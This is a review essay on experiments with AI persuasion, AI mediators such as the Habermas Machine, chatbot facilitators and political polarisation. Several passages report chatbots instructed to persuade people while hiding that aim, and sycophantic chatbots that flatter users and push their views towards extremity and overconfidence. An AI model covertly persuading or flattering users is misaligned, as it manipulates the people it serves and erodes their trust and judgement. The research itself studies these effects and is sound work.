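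In the results released in June 2026, people who had talked to Claude gave 17.2 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more. The difference was 10.8 pence (interval 6.4 to 15.1), which a later revision of the study increased to 14.7 pence. More people gave after talking to Claude, and those who gave donated larger amounts. People also rated Claude higher than the canvassers on emotional appeal and on helping them plan how to act, although Claude's instructions covered neither.

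Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that people may decide differently about larger sums than about a fraction of a pound. The £1 was also a bonus participants had just received, which is easier to give away than money set aside for something else. Still, the professionals lost by a wide margin when arguing for their own cause, and a direct comparison of this kind is better evidence than a rating scale.

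### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants to answer the questions again. Ten months had typically passed since the conversations with laypeople and debaters, and about five since those with canvassers. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also mostly faded.

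Four or five months later, people from the donation experiment received another £1 and the same choice. Those who had talked to Claude no longer gave detectably more than the control group.

Earlier studies found that between a quarter and two-fifths of a conversation's effect remained after about a month. The 2026 results suggest that the effect keeps shrinking after that, although the studies asked about different subjects. For a campaign, the timing of a conversation may matter more than whether a person or an AI conducts it. A 13-point shift could matter a great deal a few days before a vote but very little if it happened months earlier. The experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations would make the effect last longer or just annoy people.

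### Signing a petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults that were closer to ordinary politics. Chatbots tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The researchers told the chatbots not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and submitted the form.

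In a September 2025 experiment, talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points, compared with a neutral conversation about a subject such as recycling. In March 2026, with newer models, different strategies and some different petitions, the increase was 19.7 points. The chatbots also made people more likely to leave a donation with the organisation behind the petition rather than switch it to another charity, by 11.3 points in the September experiment.

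Those are large effects, but the control group had heard no case for the petition before the researchers asked whether they wanted to sign. A leaflet or a canvasser would presumably have persuaded some people too. The researchers reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions, including some with face-to-face canvassing, and found that the chatbots' effects were comparable and often larger. The comparison is only rough because the other experiments varied so much in their subjects and methods.

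Changes in opinion poorly predicted who would act. In the March experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue increased support for the petitions the most but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people make a concrete plan to sign raised signatures by 21.2 points, and leading people through a series of increasingly specific promises raised them by 20.6. A chatbot that could use every strategy raised signatures the most, by 23.7 points.

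Across the strategies, the effect on support did not correlate significantly with the effect on signing (0.18). The same was true in the earlier experiment, across 15 combinations of models and instructions (0.05). With so few strategies and combinations, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The strategies also differed much less in their effect on signing than in their effect on support, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

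Differences between participants suggest why the two might diverge. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signatures increased mostly among people who already had. Someone who has opposed factory farming for years doesn't need more facts about it, but may never have signed a petition. Campaigns have long treated persuading people and getting supporters to act as separate tasks, and chatbots seem able to do both, by somewhat different means.

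AI's advantage from supplying a lot of information may therefore matter less when the aim is action, and measuring only opinions could miss a chatbot's ability to mobilise people who already agree with it. Much also depends on how demanding the action is. Signing a petition takes a minute or two, while voting usually takes longer. Lin and colleagues' chatbots made US supporters of the candidate they were promoting only slightly more likely to say they would vote.

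## Can AI help a divided group agree?

Unlike the chatbots in the experiments described so far, an AI mediator is not assigned a side to argue. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

### How the Habermas Machine works

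Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, modelled their system on caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each person privately before proposing something to the whole group. The system handles one question at a time, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, usually for a group of five.

1. Each member spends five minutes privately writing an opinion.
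2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, judging from what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements. The members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member privately criticises that statement. The system then drafts and selects revised statements, and the group votes again.

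A full round takes about 15 minutes. Tessler and colleagues trained their reward model on earlier participants' rankings of group statements. It predicts which statement a particular person will like, unlike the reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues used for persuasion.

A small example shows how the ranking step works. Suppose three people are discussing the voting age, and the language model has drafted three statements:

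- A: Lower the voting age to 16 for all elections.
- B: Lower it to 16 for local elections only.
- C: Keep it at 18.

| Member | Predicted first choice | Predicted second choice | Predicted third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | A | B | C |
| Ben | C | B | A |
| Carol | B | A | C |

The voting rule compares the statements in pairs. B beats A two to one because Ben and Carol prefer it, and beats C two to one because Amina and Carol prefer it. B therefore wins, although only Carol ranks it first. Counting only first choices would have produced a three-way tie.

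This rule is the Schulze method. Sometimes no statement beats all the others, because one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. The method then compares chains of head-to-head victories, rating each chain by its narrowest victory. It also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. In a count of first choices, two versions of a popular compromise could each lose to a less popular statement.

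Ben might then object that many 16-year-olds would just vote the way their parents do. A revised statement could include his worry, or a proposal to try the change in one region first.

### How often the machine's statements won

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, randomly choosing one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators had training in writing group statements and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time.

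This is a modest lead over mediators who were not professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and participants tended to favour longer statements. But they still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. The machine wrote each statement in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

Maximising approval did not seem to make the machine's statements bland, as 155 people from outside the groups rated them clearer and more informative than the mediators'. The raters saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised people's opinions, or in whether they included the minority's view.

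Blandness may be harder to avoid in larger groups, since a statement that satisfies a thousand people must avoid many more objections. Tessler and colleagues expect the method to work for hundreds of people, but they tested it only on groups of up to five. Members of the team have since suggested working in stages. For example, a thousand residents would first find common ground in groups of ten, and the machine would then look for common ground among the groups' statements.

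Revising the statements in response to members' criticisms made them more popular. Participants chose the revised statement over the first winning one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it simply because they had put more work into it, so in a further experiment all 245 participants wrote criticisms, but the machine used them for only some of the revised statements. Groups ranked those statements higher than the ones it had revised without using the criticisms.

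### Agreeing on a statement and changing one's mind

People can agree on a statement without changing their opinions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that "common ground" consists of propositions people accept for the purpose of a conversation, not necessarily deep personal beliefs. People may also endorse a group statement because it seems a fair outcome. Tessler and colleagues therefore asked people for their own positions before and after the discussions.

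Each group's agreement score was the larger side's share of the group minus the smaller side's. If four members out of five agree with a proposal and one disagrees, the group scores 80 minus 20, or 60 points. Across three sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, the average score rose by about 8 points. One person switching from the minority to the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average rise equals about one such switch in every five groups. In one of the three sets, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

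In 60% of rounds, participants said afterwards that their view had not changed, and in 30% they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet two-thirds of the time, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. So in at least a quarter of all cases, people reported no change but still preferred the group's wording to their own.

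In a comparison involving 372 people, participants read and rated one another's written opinions instead of group statements, and their groups ended as divided as they had started. But these participants did not talk to each other either, so the experiment can't show whether the machine works better than a conversation.

The convergence may depend on having a good statement, whether a person or a machine writes it. In rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's, members' views converged by a similar amount.

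One objection to the whole approach is that participants never meet. Privacy lets them write without worrying what the others will think, but they lose the chance to get to know each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post about the machine, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. After the weekend in Dallas, Democrats and Republicans had moved closer on policy and felt much warmer towards each other. Tessler and colleagues report convergence on policy, but there is little reason to expect the same warmth between people who have only read a summary of each other's views.

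Others object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's theory, because Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. This is a fairer criticism of the name than of the method. A group statement can set out where members agree and where they still differ, which could give them an agenda for their next discussion.

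### What happened to minorities

An AI mediator could win approval by siding with the majority. To test for this, Tessler and colleagues used software that turns text into numbers, and placed each opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements. This rose to 36% in the revised statements, presumably because they had more to criticise in the first versions.

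The measure is rough, since an opinion's place on the line correlated only moderately (0.64) with the rating its writer gave. Giving a minority extra weight in the text also did not stop it losing members. The original majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no sign that people moved towards the majority just because they saw more statements on its side.

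### A virtual citizens' assembly

In a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of people discusses a public question, often to advise a government. Most participants in the other experiments came from a website for paid studies, so Tessler and colleagues also recruited a group of 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, income and region. The group used the machine to discuss nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions in 2023. Unlike participants in most real assemblies, they did not hear from experts.

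Division within groups fell about as much as in the earlier experiments. Opinions across the whole assembly also moved in a common direction on five of the nine questions.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
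| Reach net zero carbon emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the changes in views on prisons and asylum, and weaker for the other three changes. Views on Brexit did not change, much like views in Dallas on the most familiar subjects.

Four of the five changes were to the left, which could mean that the language model was biased that way and influenced the assembly. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards a position when more of their statements favoured it. They found a weak relationship that could easily be due to chance. This is evidence against a large bias, but a test of this size could have missed a small one.

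### The power of whoever designs the mediator

The designers of an AI mediator make choices that affect what a group agrees on, even if the mediator has no political bias. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports an argument by Palomo Hernández that the training data, the goal a system optimises and the way it combines opinions all carry assumptions about what deliberation is for. In the Habermas Machine, for example, a different voting rule could give more weight to the people who dislike a statement most. Its developers also chose the questions and screened out those likely to provoke offensive comments.

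The facilitator of a live discussion can influence the group's decision without anyone planning it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three people five minutes to discuss how to divide money between three charities. The researchers donated $7,200 in total, giving more weight to groups that agreed more closely. In the larger of their two studies, 675 people each took part in three discussions: one with an AI that mostly summarised, one with an AI that mostly asked questions, and one with no facilitator.

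The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. They had little room to, because a typical group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first discussion. But the facilitators did change where some of the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning AI than with no AI, and 3.8 points less with the summarising AI. Transcripts suggest this happened because the AI often repeated the splits that members proposed, including unusual ones, which may have made an outlying figure look like a natural starting point.

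Parisi and colleagues found these shifts in an exploratory analysis of nine charities, so the exact sizes need confirming. Still, summarising seems among the most harmless things a facilitator can do, and participants were unlikely to notice its influence. They preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than before, and they wrote slightly fewer messages.

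Several remedies could limit a designer's power, although none removes it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a "system card", a public document describing what a tool does and what it depends on. According to its sample card for the Habermas Machine, the system does not inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) suggests mathematical guarantees about how a system represents people's opinions, since an AI summary may leave out essential details or distort what someone meant. Tests like the one with the charities could also reveal a facilitator's influence before anyone uses it for a public decision.

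AI facilitators may be more useful when a group has a correct answer to find. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to choose the right candidate from several. Groups on their own chose correctly 32.6% of the time. With each of two versions of an AI facilitator, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) did. With so few groups, the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. Political disagreements are partly about facts and partly about values, and this kind of help probably applies mainly to the facts.

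### Politer messages about guns

AI can also help opponents who talk to each other directly. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested their AI writing assistant on 1,574 Americans, each paired with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, one person had the assistant, which ran on GPT-3. On every other turn, it offered that person three ways to reword a message before sending it. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's right to a different view, and one was simply more polite.

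If someone typed, "You people just want to take everyone's guns," the assistant might suggest, "I can see that you care about safety, but I worry that these laws would go too far." Users accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. According to an analysis of the messages, the rewording changed their tone but not their topics.

The assistant benefited the user's partner most. When it had offered the user at least one suggestion, the partner rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats of similar length. Partners were also about 2.5 points more willing to respect their opponents' right to express their views, and about 6 points more willing in chats long enough for four suggestions. Users also became more willing to respect that right, but there was no clear evidence that they found the conversation better.

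Only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to full length, so the 6-point figure applies to people who were willing to keep talking. Argyle and colleagues compared them with people whose unassisted chats also ran to full length, which is fair if the suggestions did not affect who stayed.

Opinions about gun laws changed slightly during the chats, but no more with the assistant than without it. The researchers had hoped for this, because they wanted the assistant to improve conversations without persuading anyone. Nearly three months later, they found no lasting effect on how participants viewed their opponents.

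Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, found a similar pattern in the UK and the US. They used a language model to vary the tone of political messages, the reasons given and the willingness to compromise. Improving all three made a high-quality reply 1.6 to 2 times as likely and made people more open to other views, but did not measurably change people's positions on the issue.

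### Asking questions instead of supplying answers

If software supplies tactful phrases and compromises, people may lose the habit of finding their own. The gun experiment lasted for one conversation, so it could not show whether regular users become worse at talking to opponents without the assistant. Its effects on attitudes disappeared within three months, which gives no reason to think that a single session teaches a lasting skill.

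One way to reduce this risk is to have the AI ask questions and leave the reasoning to people. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans. Participants read a neutral briefing on a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, and then spent seven minutes on one of three tasks. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy by text in groups of three, without AI.

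A language model scored the discussions on qualities such as giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for agreement. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected alone. The benefit appeared mainly in groups whose members disagreed. Reflecting alone did not improve discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than watching the video did.

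Google's Gemma model both ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scores may have been biased towards the style of reasoning the chatbot had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared Gemma's scores with those of another model, had people check a sample of 108 messages, and concluded that Gemma's scores were reliable.

By the end, people's opinions had changed by about the same amount in all three conditions. Those who talked to the chatbot had changed their opinions more before the discussion and less during it. The questions therefore seem to have prepared people to talk without pushing them towards a conclusion. Because the discussion followed immediately, the study doesn't show whether they would argue any better a month later.

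*Agora* (2026) describes a system meant to teach people, through practice, to find a consensus for themselves. It uses interviews with real people to predict who would support a policy proposal and why. Users can then change the proposal and see how the predicted support shifts.

AI can also add arguments that a like-minded group has missed. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that a bot widened the range of arguments in discussions about using AI in health care, even when participants knew it was an AI.

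### Automated moderators in real deliberations

The longest record of software running real public deliberations comes from a video platform that Stanford University researchers built for deliberative polls. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the platform, which more than 30,000 people used between 2018 and 2025. The largest event, in December 2022, brought together 7,863 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying and harassment in virtual worlds.

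The platform divides participants into groups of about 8 to 15 and does much of a moderator's routine work. It shows a queue of speakers, limits how long each can talk and privately encourages quiet members to contribute. Sometimes it suggests an argument from the briefing that the group has barely discussed. It also flags abusive language, and participants can report problems to a human supervisor.

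The platform does not summarise the discussion, check facts or propose a compromise, so it is much more like an automatic chairperson than like the Habermas Machine. Its designers have less influence over what people say, although somebody still has to choose the agenda and the arguments in it.

Two randomised trials have compared the platform with human moderators. In Finland in 2023, researchers assigned people to meet in person with a moderator, to meet by ordinary video call with a moderator, or to use the platform without one. Opinions changed by similar amounts in all three. A 2025 trial in Nepal, on agricultural policy, was audio-only and had more technical difficulties, but Gelauff and colleagues report that the results were mostly the same.

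These trials suggest that software can replace the moderator of a well-prepared discussion, but not that it makes the discussion better. Replacing the moderator would save much of the cost of an event like the one in Dallas. Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge that online events lose the coffee breaks and shared meals at which people get to know each other, and that attendance is less predictable. Participants also need a good internet connection and somewhere quiet to sit, which not everyone has.

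Other tools summarise what people say in public consultations. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), a consultant's blog post, describes one called Dembrane. People talk in small groups and record the conversation on their phones. The software transcribes it and identifies the main themes while everyone is still in the room, so that they can correct its interpretation. That is a sensible safeguard against distorted summaries, but the post describes a product and does not report a trial. Randomised evidence on such tools in official consultations is hard to find.

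*Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI can combine hundreds or thousands of opinions, but participants still need time to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but people would miss the chance to hear the other side and reconsider.

Some people may also refuse to take part because of the AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports that people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI than one run by humans. This reluctance was strongest among people who saw few benefits in AI and disappeared among those who saw large benefits. An assembly that advertised an AI mediator could therefore attract too many AI enthusiasts, and even a perfectly fair mediator couldn't correct that imbalance.

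## Do chatbot conversations narrow or widen political divides?

An AI mediator works with a whole group at once, but most people talk to a chatbot alone. Millions of these conversations could narrow or widen a country's political divides, depending on what the chatbot presents to each side and how much of it each side accepts.

A made-up example shows the arithmetic. Suppose two camps rate a policy at 30 and 70 out of 100 on average, and each camp moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the position its chatbot presents. Then:

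new gap = (1 − *a*) × old gap + *a* × gap between the two positions

If *a* is 0.1, each camp moves a tenth of the way.

| Position presented to the camp at 30 | Position presented to the camp at 70 | Where the camps end up | Gap (40 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 32 and 68 | 36 |
| 90 | 90 | 36 and 72 | 36 |
| 40 | 60 | 31 and 69 | 38 |
| 10 | 90 | 28 and 72 | 44 |

A chatbot that argues for the same position to everyone shrinks the gap by a tenth, even when that position is as extreme as 90. One that leans towards each user's side can also bring the camps together, as in the third row, if the positions it presents are closer together than the camps are. The gap grows only when those positions are further apart than the camps.

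This assumes that both camps are equally easy to persuade. If the camp at 30 distrusts the chatbot and does not move, while the camp at 70 moves a tenth of the way towards 90, the gap grows from 40 to 42 even though both heard the same argument.

### Discussing policy with an ordinary chatbot

Most chatbots in persuasion experiments were told to argue for one side. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) assigned their chatbots no side and asked people to treat them as discussion partners. They then compared the changes in opinion with those from four US deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, including the weekend in Dallas.

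The experiment involved 4,088 Americans and 65 proposals from those polls. Half of the 12 topics were about how AI chatbots should behave, and the others included taxes, benefits, voting rules and climate policy. Each participant rated one topic's proposals from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models and rated the proposals again. The models, each from a different company, included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of participants discussed their topic, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest chatted about travel as a control group.

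Support for proposals tended to move in the same direction after the chatbot conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. This was true of both the political proposals and those about AI, including when the researchers looked at party groups separately. The control group showed no sign of this pattern. About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. The changes were modest compared with those in experiments in which researchers tell chatbots to persuade.

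The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated them quite differently. GPT-5, for example, scored lower than the other models on most of the rated qualities, such as how accurate and enjoyable its replies were.

Hewitt and colleagues chose deliberative polls as a standard because people can agree that a process is fair without agreeing on the right outcome. If a chatbot moves opinion in the same direction as balanced briefings and discussion with opponents, that is some reason to think its influence is benign. It is not proof, because the chatbot may change people's minds in a different way. Somebody also has to choose what goes into a poll's briefing, and a chatbot with better information could be right to lead people to different conclusions. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise against training models to match the polls.

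The chatbots did not bring people closer together, however. In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had shrunk by 0.31 points on these proposals. After the chatbot conversations, it was 0.03 points wider, a change that could easily be due to chance. The estimate is imprecise, and the gap could have narrowed by about a tenth of a point, but a fall as large as the one in the polls is very unlikely.

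The overall spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation, rose by about 0.1 points after the chatbot conversations, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The rise was statistically significant in the before-and-after comparison. But it did not differ significantly from the change in the control group, so answering the same questions twice may account for some of it. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the chatbots lacked the unifying effect of a deliberative poll, but only weak evidence that they made people more divided.

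Opinions could move in the same direction as in the polls without the gap narrowing, because both parties may have shifted together.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference, since a chatbot is more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this. The polls also gave people many hours with opponents they could see and get to know, unlike a ten-minute chat.

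### Steering people towards the middle

A chatbot can reduce disagreement when someone instructs it to. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, asked 811 Americans how much the US should support Ukraine, on a seven-point scale from stopping all support to doing whatever it takes to win. Walter excluded people who chose the middle answer, which was to keep support at its current level. Half of the participants then chatted for six minutes with a version of GPT-4o that tried to persuade them to choose the middle answer, using arguments Walter had checked for accuracy.

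The gap between liberals and conservatives fell by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58, but did not change in the control group. Most participants did not change their answer, but a minority moved far enough to shift the average. Liberals and conservatives were about equally easy to persuade.

About a month later, 70% of participants answered the question again in what looked like an unrelated survey from a different researcher. Those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were still closer to the middle than the control group. Most of the experiments on feelings towards opponents have not shown an effect that lasted this long.

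Walter calls the control group's chatbot neutral, but it was instructed to make participants feel validated and more confident in their opinion. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from the control chatbot making people less likely to change their views.

In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter compared the chatbot with two alternatives. Some participants talked to a person from the other side, who could earn $1 by changing the participant's mind. Others just read the list of arguments that the chatbot and the human persuaders had. All three groups moved slightly towards the middle, with no significant difference between them, and the list did at least as well as the chatbot.

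This experiment had no group that went without persuasion, and Walter again excluded people who started in the middle, so some of the movement could be the statistical drift towards the middle described earlier. The comparison between the three methods is fair, but the size of their effects is less certain.

People closer to the middle of a scale are not necessarily right, or even better informed. Walter chose the midpoint because it was a natural place for people with different politics to settle. A government or campaign could give the same chatbot a different target, and if the chatbot persuaded both camps equally, the gap between them would still shrink.

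### Hearing the other side's arguments

Teachers sometimes ask students to argue against their own opinion, hoping they will come to understand the other side. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works with an AI partner. The researchers had 469 Americans argue with a chatbot about issues such as postal voting and oil drilling, for either their own side or the opposite one. Another 58 people wrote an essay without AI.

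People who defended their own opinion to a chatbot moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side than people who played devil's advocate. The researchers had expected the reverse. The result is probably explained by the chatbot always taking the opposite side to the participant. Someone who opposed postal voting and argued against it read arguments in its favour, while someone who opposed it but had to defend it read a fluent case for what they already believed.

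Defending their own side against the chatbot moved participants' opinions by 0.43 SD compared with writing an essay for it. Participants who argued for the opposing side moved no further with the chatbot than when writing alone. Both comparisons are rough because so few participants wrote essays.

A smaller experiment also found that opposition can shift or weaken opinions. For *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 83 students whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. A GPT-3.5 chatbot then disagreed with everything they said, agreed with everything, or gave one argument for each side. Afterwards, 59% of the students who met constant disagreement changed their answer or became unsure, compared with 33% of those who met agreement and 31% of those who heard both sides. Only the difference between the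 disagreement and both-sides groups was statistically significant.

The students then discussed the same question by text with a person who was in fact a research assistant following a script, which began with disagreement. Students whose chatbot had agreed with them expressed agreement in 49% of their replies to this person, compared with 31% for students whose chatbot had opposed them. An agreeable chatbot may make people more agreeable, even towards someone who disagrees with them. However, the research assistant also steered every conversation towards consensus, which real opponents rarely do. Students trusted the opposing chatbot less than the others, though they often praised its reasoning.

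Chatbots that disagree with users may affect moderates differently from people with more extreme views. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that tried to persuade them by appealing to political values. An exploratory reading of the transcripts suggested that moderates were easier to convince, while some people with more extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. Because the reading was exploratory and the large tests of factual corrections described earlier found no backfire, this pattern is better treated as a hypothesis than as evidence that chatbots harden extremists.

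### Feelings towards opponents

Changes in opinion are a poor guide to whether people come to like their opponents more. Walter's Ukraine chatbot brought opinions closer together, but it did not improve people's feelings towards those who disagreed with them or strengthen their belief that such people shared their moral values. The only improvement was in how well they said they could understand someone with a different view. In the immigration experiment, talking to the chatbot made opponents seem more morally similar, but participants who did so gave no more money to an opponent than those who had talked to a person or read the text.

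Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, found almost the opposite pattern. They asked whether people warm to opponents mainly when those opponents surprise them. This is hard to test with real people, because a Republican who talks to a Democrat usually meets someone who disagrees. With a chatbot, researchers can combine any party with any opinion.

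In the experiment, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue and described their position on it. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1 then presented itself as a supporter of their own party or the opposing one, and either agreed or disagreed with their position. For example, a Democrat who disliked tariffs might talk to a "Republican" chatbot that disliked them too. The conversations had up to four exchanges.

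Kim and colleagues compared every group with people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion, the most common kind of political conversation. Affective polarisation was 5.3 points lower among people whose chatbot supported the other party but agreed with them, mostly because they felt warmer towards that party. It was 3.1 points lower among those whose chatbot supported their own party but disagreed with them, mostly because they felt cooler towards their own side. Both effects count as reductions in polarisation by the usual measure, but few people worried about political hatred would welcome the second as much as the first.

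Talking to a chatbot that disagreed with the participant also seemed to reduce affective polarisation, by 3.0 points. The effect disappeared when the researchers included only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. The reduction may have come from the chatbot's instructions to stay civil.

The conversations also reduced perceived issue polarisation, which is how far apart people thought the parties were on their chosen issue. It fell by 9.6 points after people talked to an opponent who agreed with them and by 4.6 points after they talked to a party colleague who disagreed. People's own positions did not measurably change.

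Americans often have distorted ideas of where each party stands, so a smaller perceived gap might be more accurate. But the chatbot played an invented Republican whose opinion depended on the participant's experimental group rather than on what Republicans think. If few real Republicans share the participant's view, the conversation could leave people with a friendlier but less accurate picture of Republicans.

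At least four weeks later, 82% of participants answered the questions again, and all but one of the effects had disappeared. People whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their party as further from their own position. Participants also found the surprising conversations less satisfying, so they might not seek them out. Kim and colleagues present the chatbot as a way to study political contact, not as a treatment for polarisation.

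Zhu and colleagues found that both opinion and affective polarisation fell. People who defended their own side against the chatbot viewed supporters and opponents of their position less differently than in their own earlier answers, by 0.27 SD after a friendly discussion and 0.34 SD after a debate. This improvement was 0.21 SD larger than among people who played devil's advocate, who did better in a friendly discussion than in a debate. When the researchers combined both kinds of argument, however, talking to the AI did not reduce affective polarisation more than writing an essay did.

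People who defended their own side against the chatbot also became less supportive of democratic norms than those who did so in an essay (a difference of 0.35 SD). This comparison again relies on very few essay writers, so the result may not hold up. But Santoro and Broockman also found that warmer feelings did not make people more protective of democratic norms.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports similar gains in warmth. After talking to a chatbot, people rated the other party 4.3 points higher. The gap between their ratings of the two parties fell from 53.4 to 47.2 among Democrats and from 45.1 to 39.9 among Republicans. Ratings of their own party fell by only about 1 point, so most of the narrowing came from warmer ratings of the other party. These figures compare people's answers before and after the conversation, so some of the change could come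 from participants being polite to the researchers.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

The chatbots that reduced polarisation all had a purpose that an ordinary assistant lacks. Without one, an assistant may just agree with the user. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five early models 333 opinions on subjects such as abortion and climate change, and the models agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That study was about personal conduct. A single flattering conversation made participants less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict.

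*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four models. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and thought them unbiased, but considered the challenging ones highly biased.

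The sycophantic chatbots affected users' opinions by supplying one-sided facts, while users enjoyed the conversations because of the validation. The arguments in Sunstein's like-minded groups were similarly lopsided. The finding also suggests that a chatbot could be warm towards its users without making them more extreme if it gave them both sides of the evidence.

These chatbots were instructed to be agreeable or disagreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models in the same experiments had no effect on political attitudes, and that even the instructed ones only sometimes changed them. The results therefore show what a very sycophantic chatbot could do, rather than what today's assistants do by default.

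Conlon and Schwardmann ran an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 decisions that economists often study, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Each participant made ten of these decisions. For each one, they first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to their final choice.

The chatbot was sycophantic, giving on average 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected people to move further apart. Convergence was at least marginally significant in ten of the 30 decisions, and divergence was marginally significant in one.

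A second version of the chatbot had instructions to be even more flattering. It brought people together less than the first, but did not drive them further apart than having no chat.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people learn useful things from a biased adviser and allow for its bias. If someone expects a chatbot to praise any plan, they learn little from its praise but can still learn from the facts it mentions. In line with this, people's choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments. People who had chatted were also slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. The chatbot also resembles the one in the third row of the opening table, which leans towards each user but presents different users with positions that are closer together than their own.

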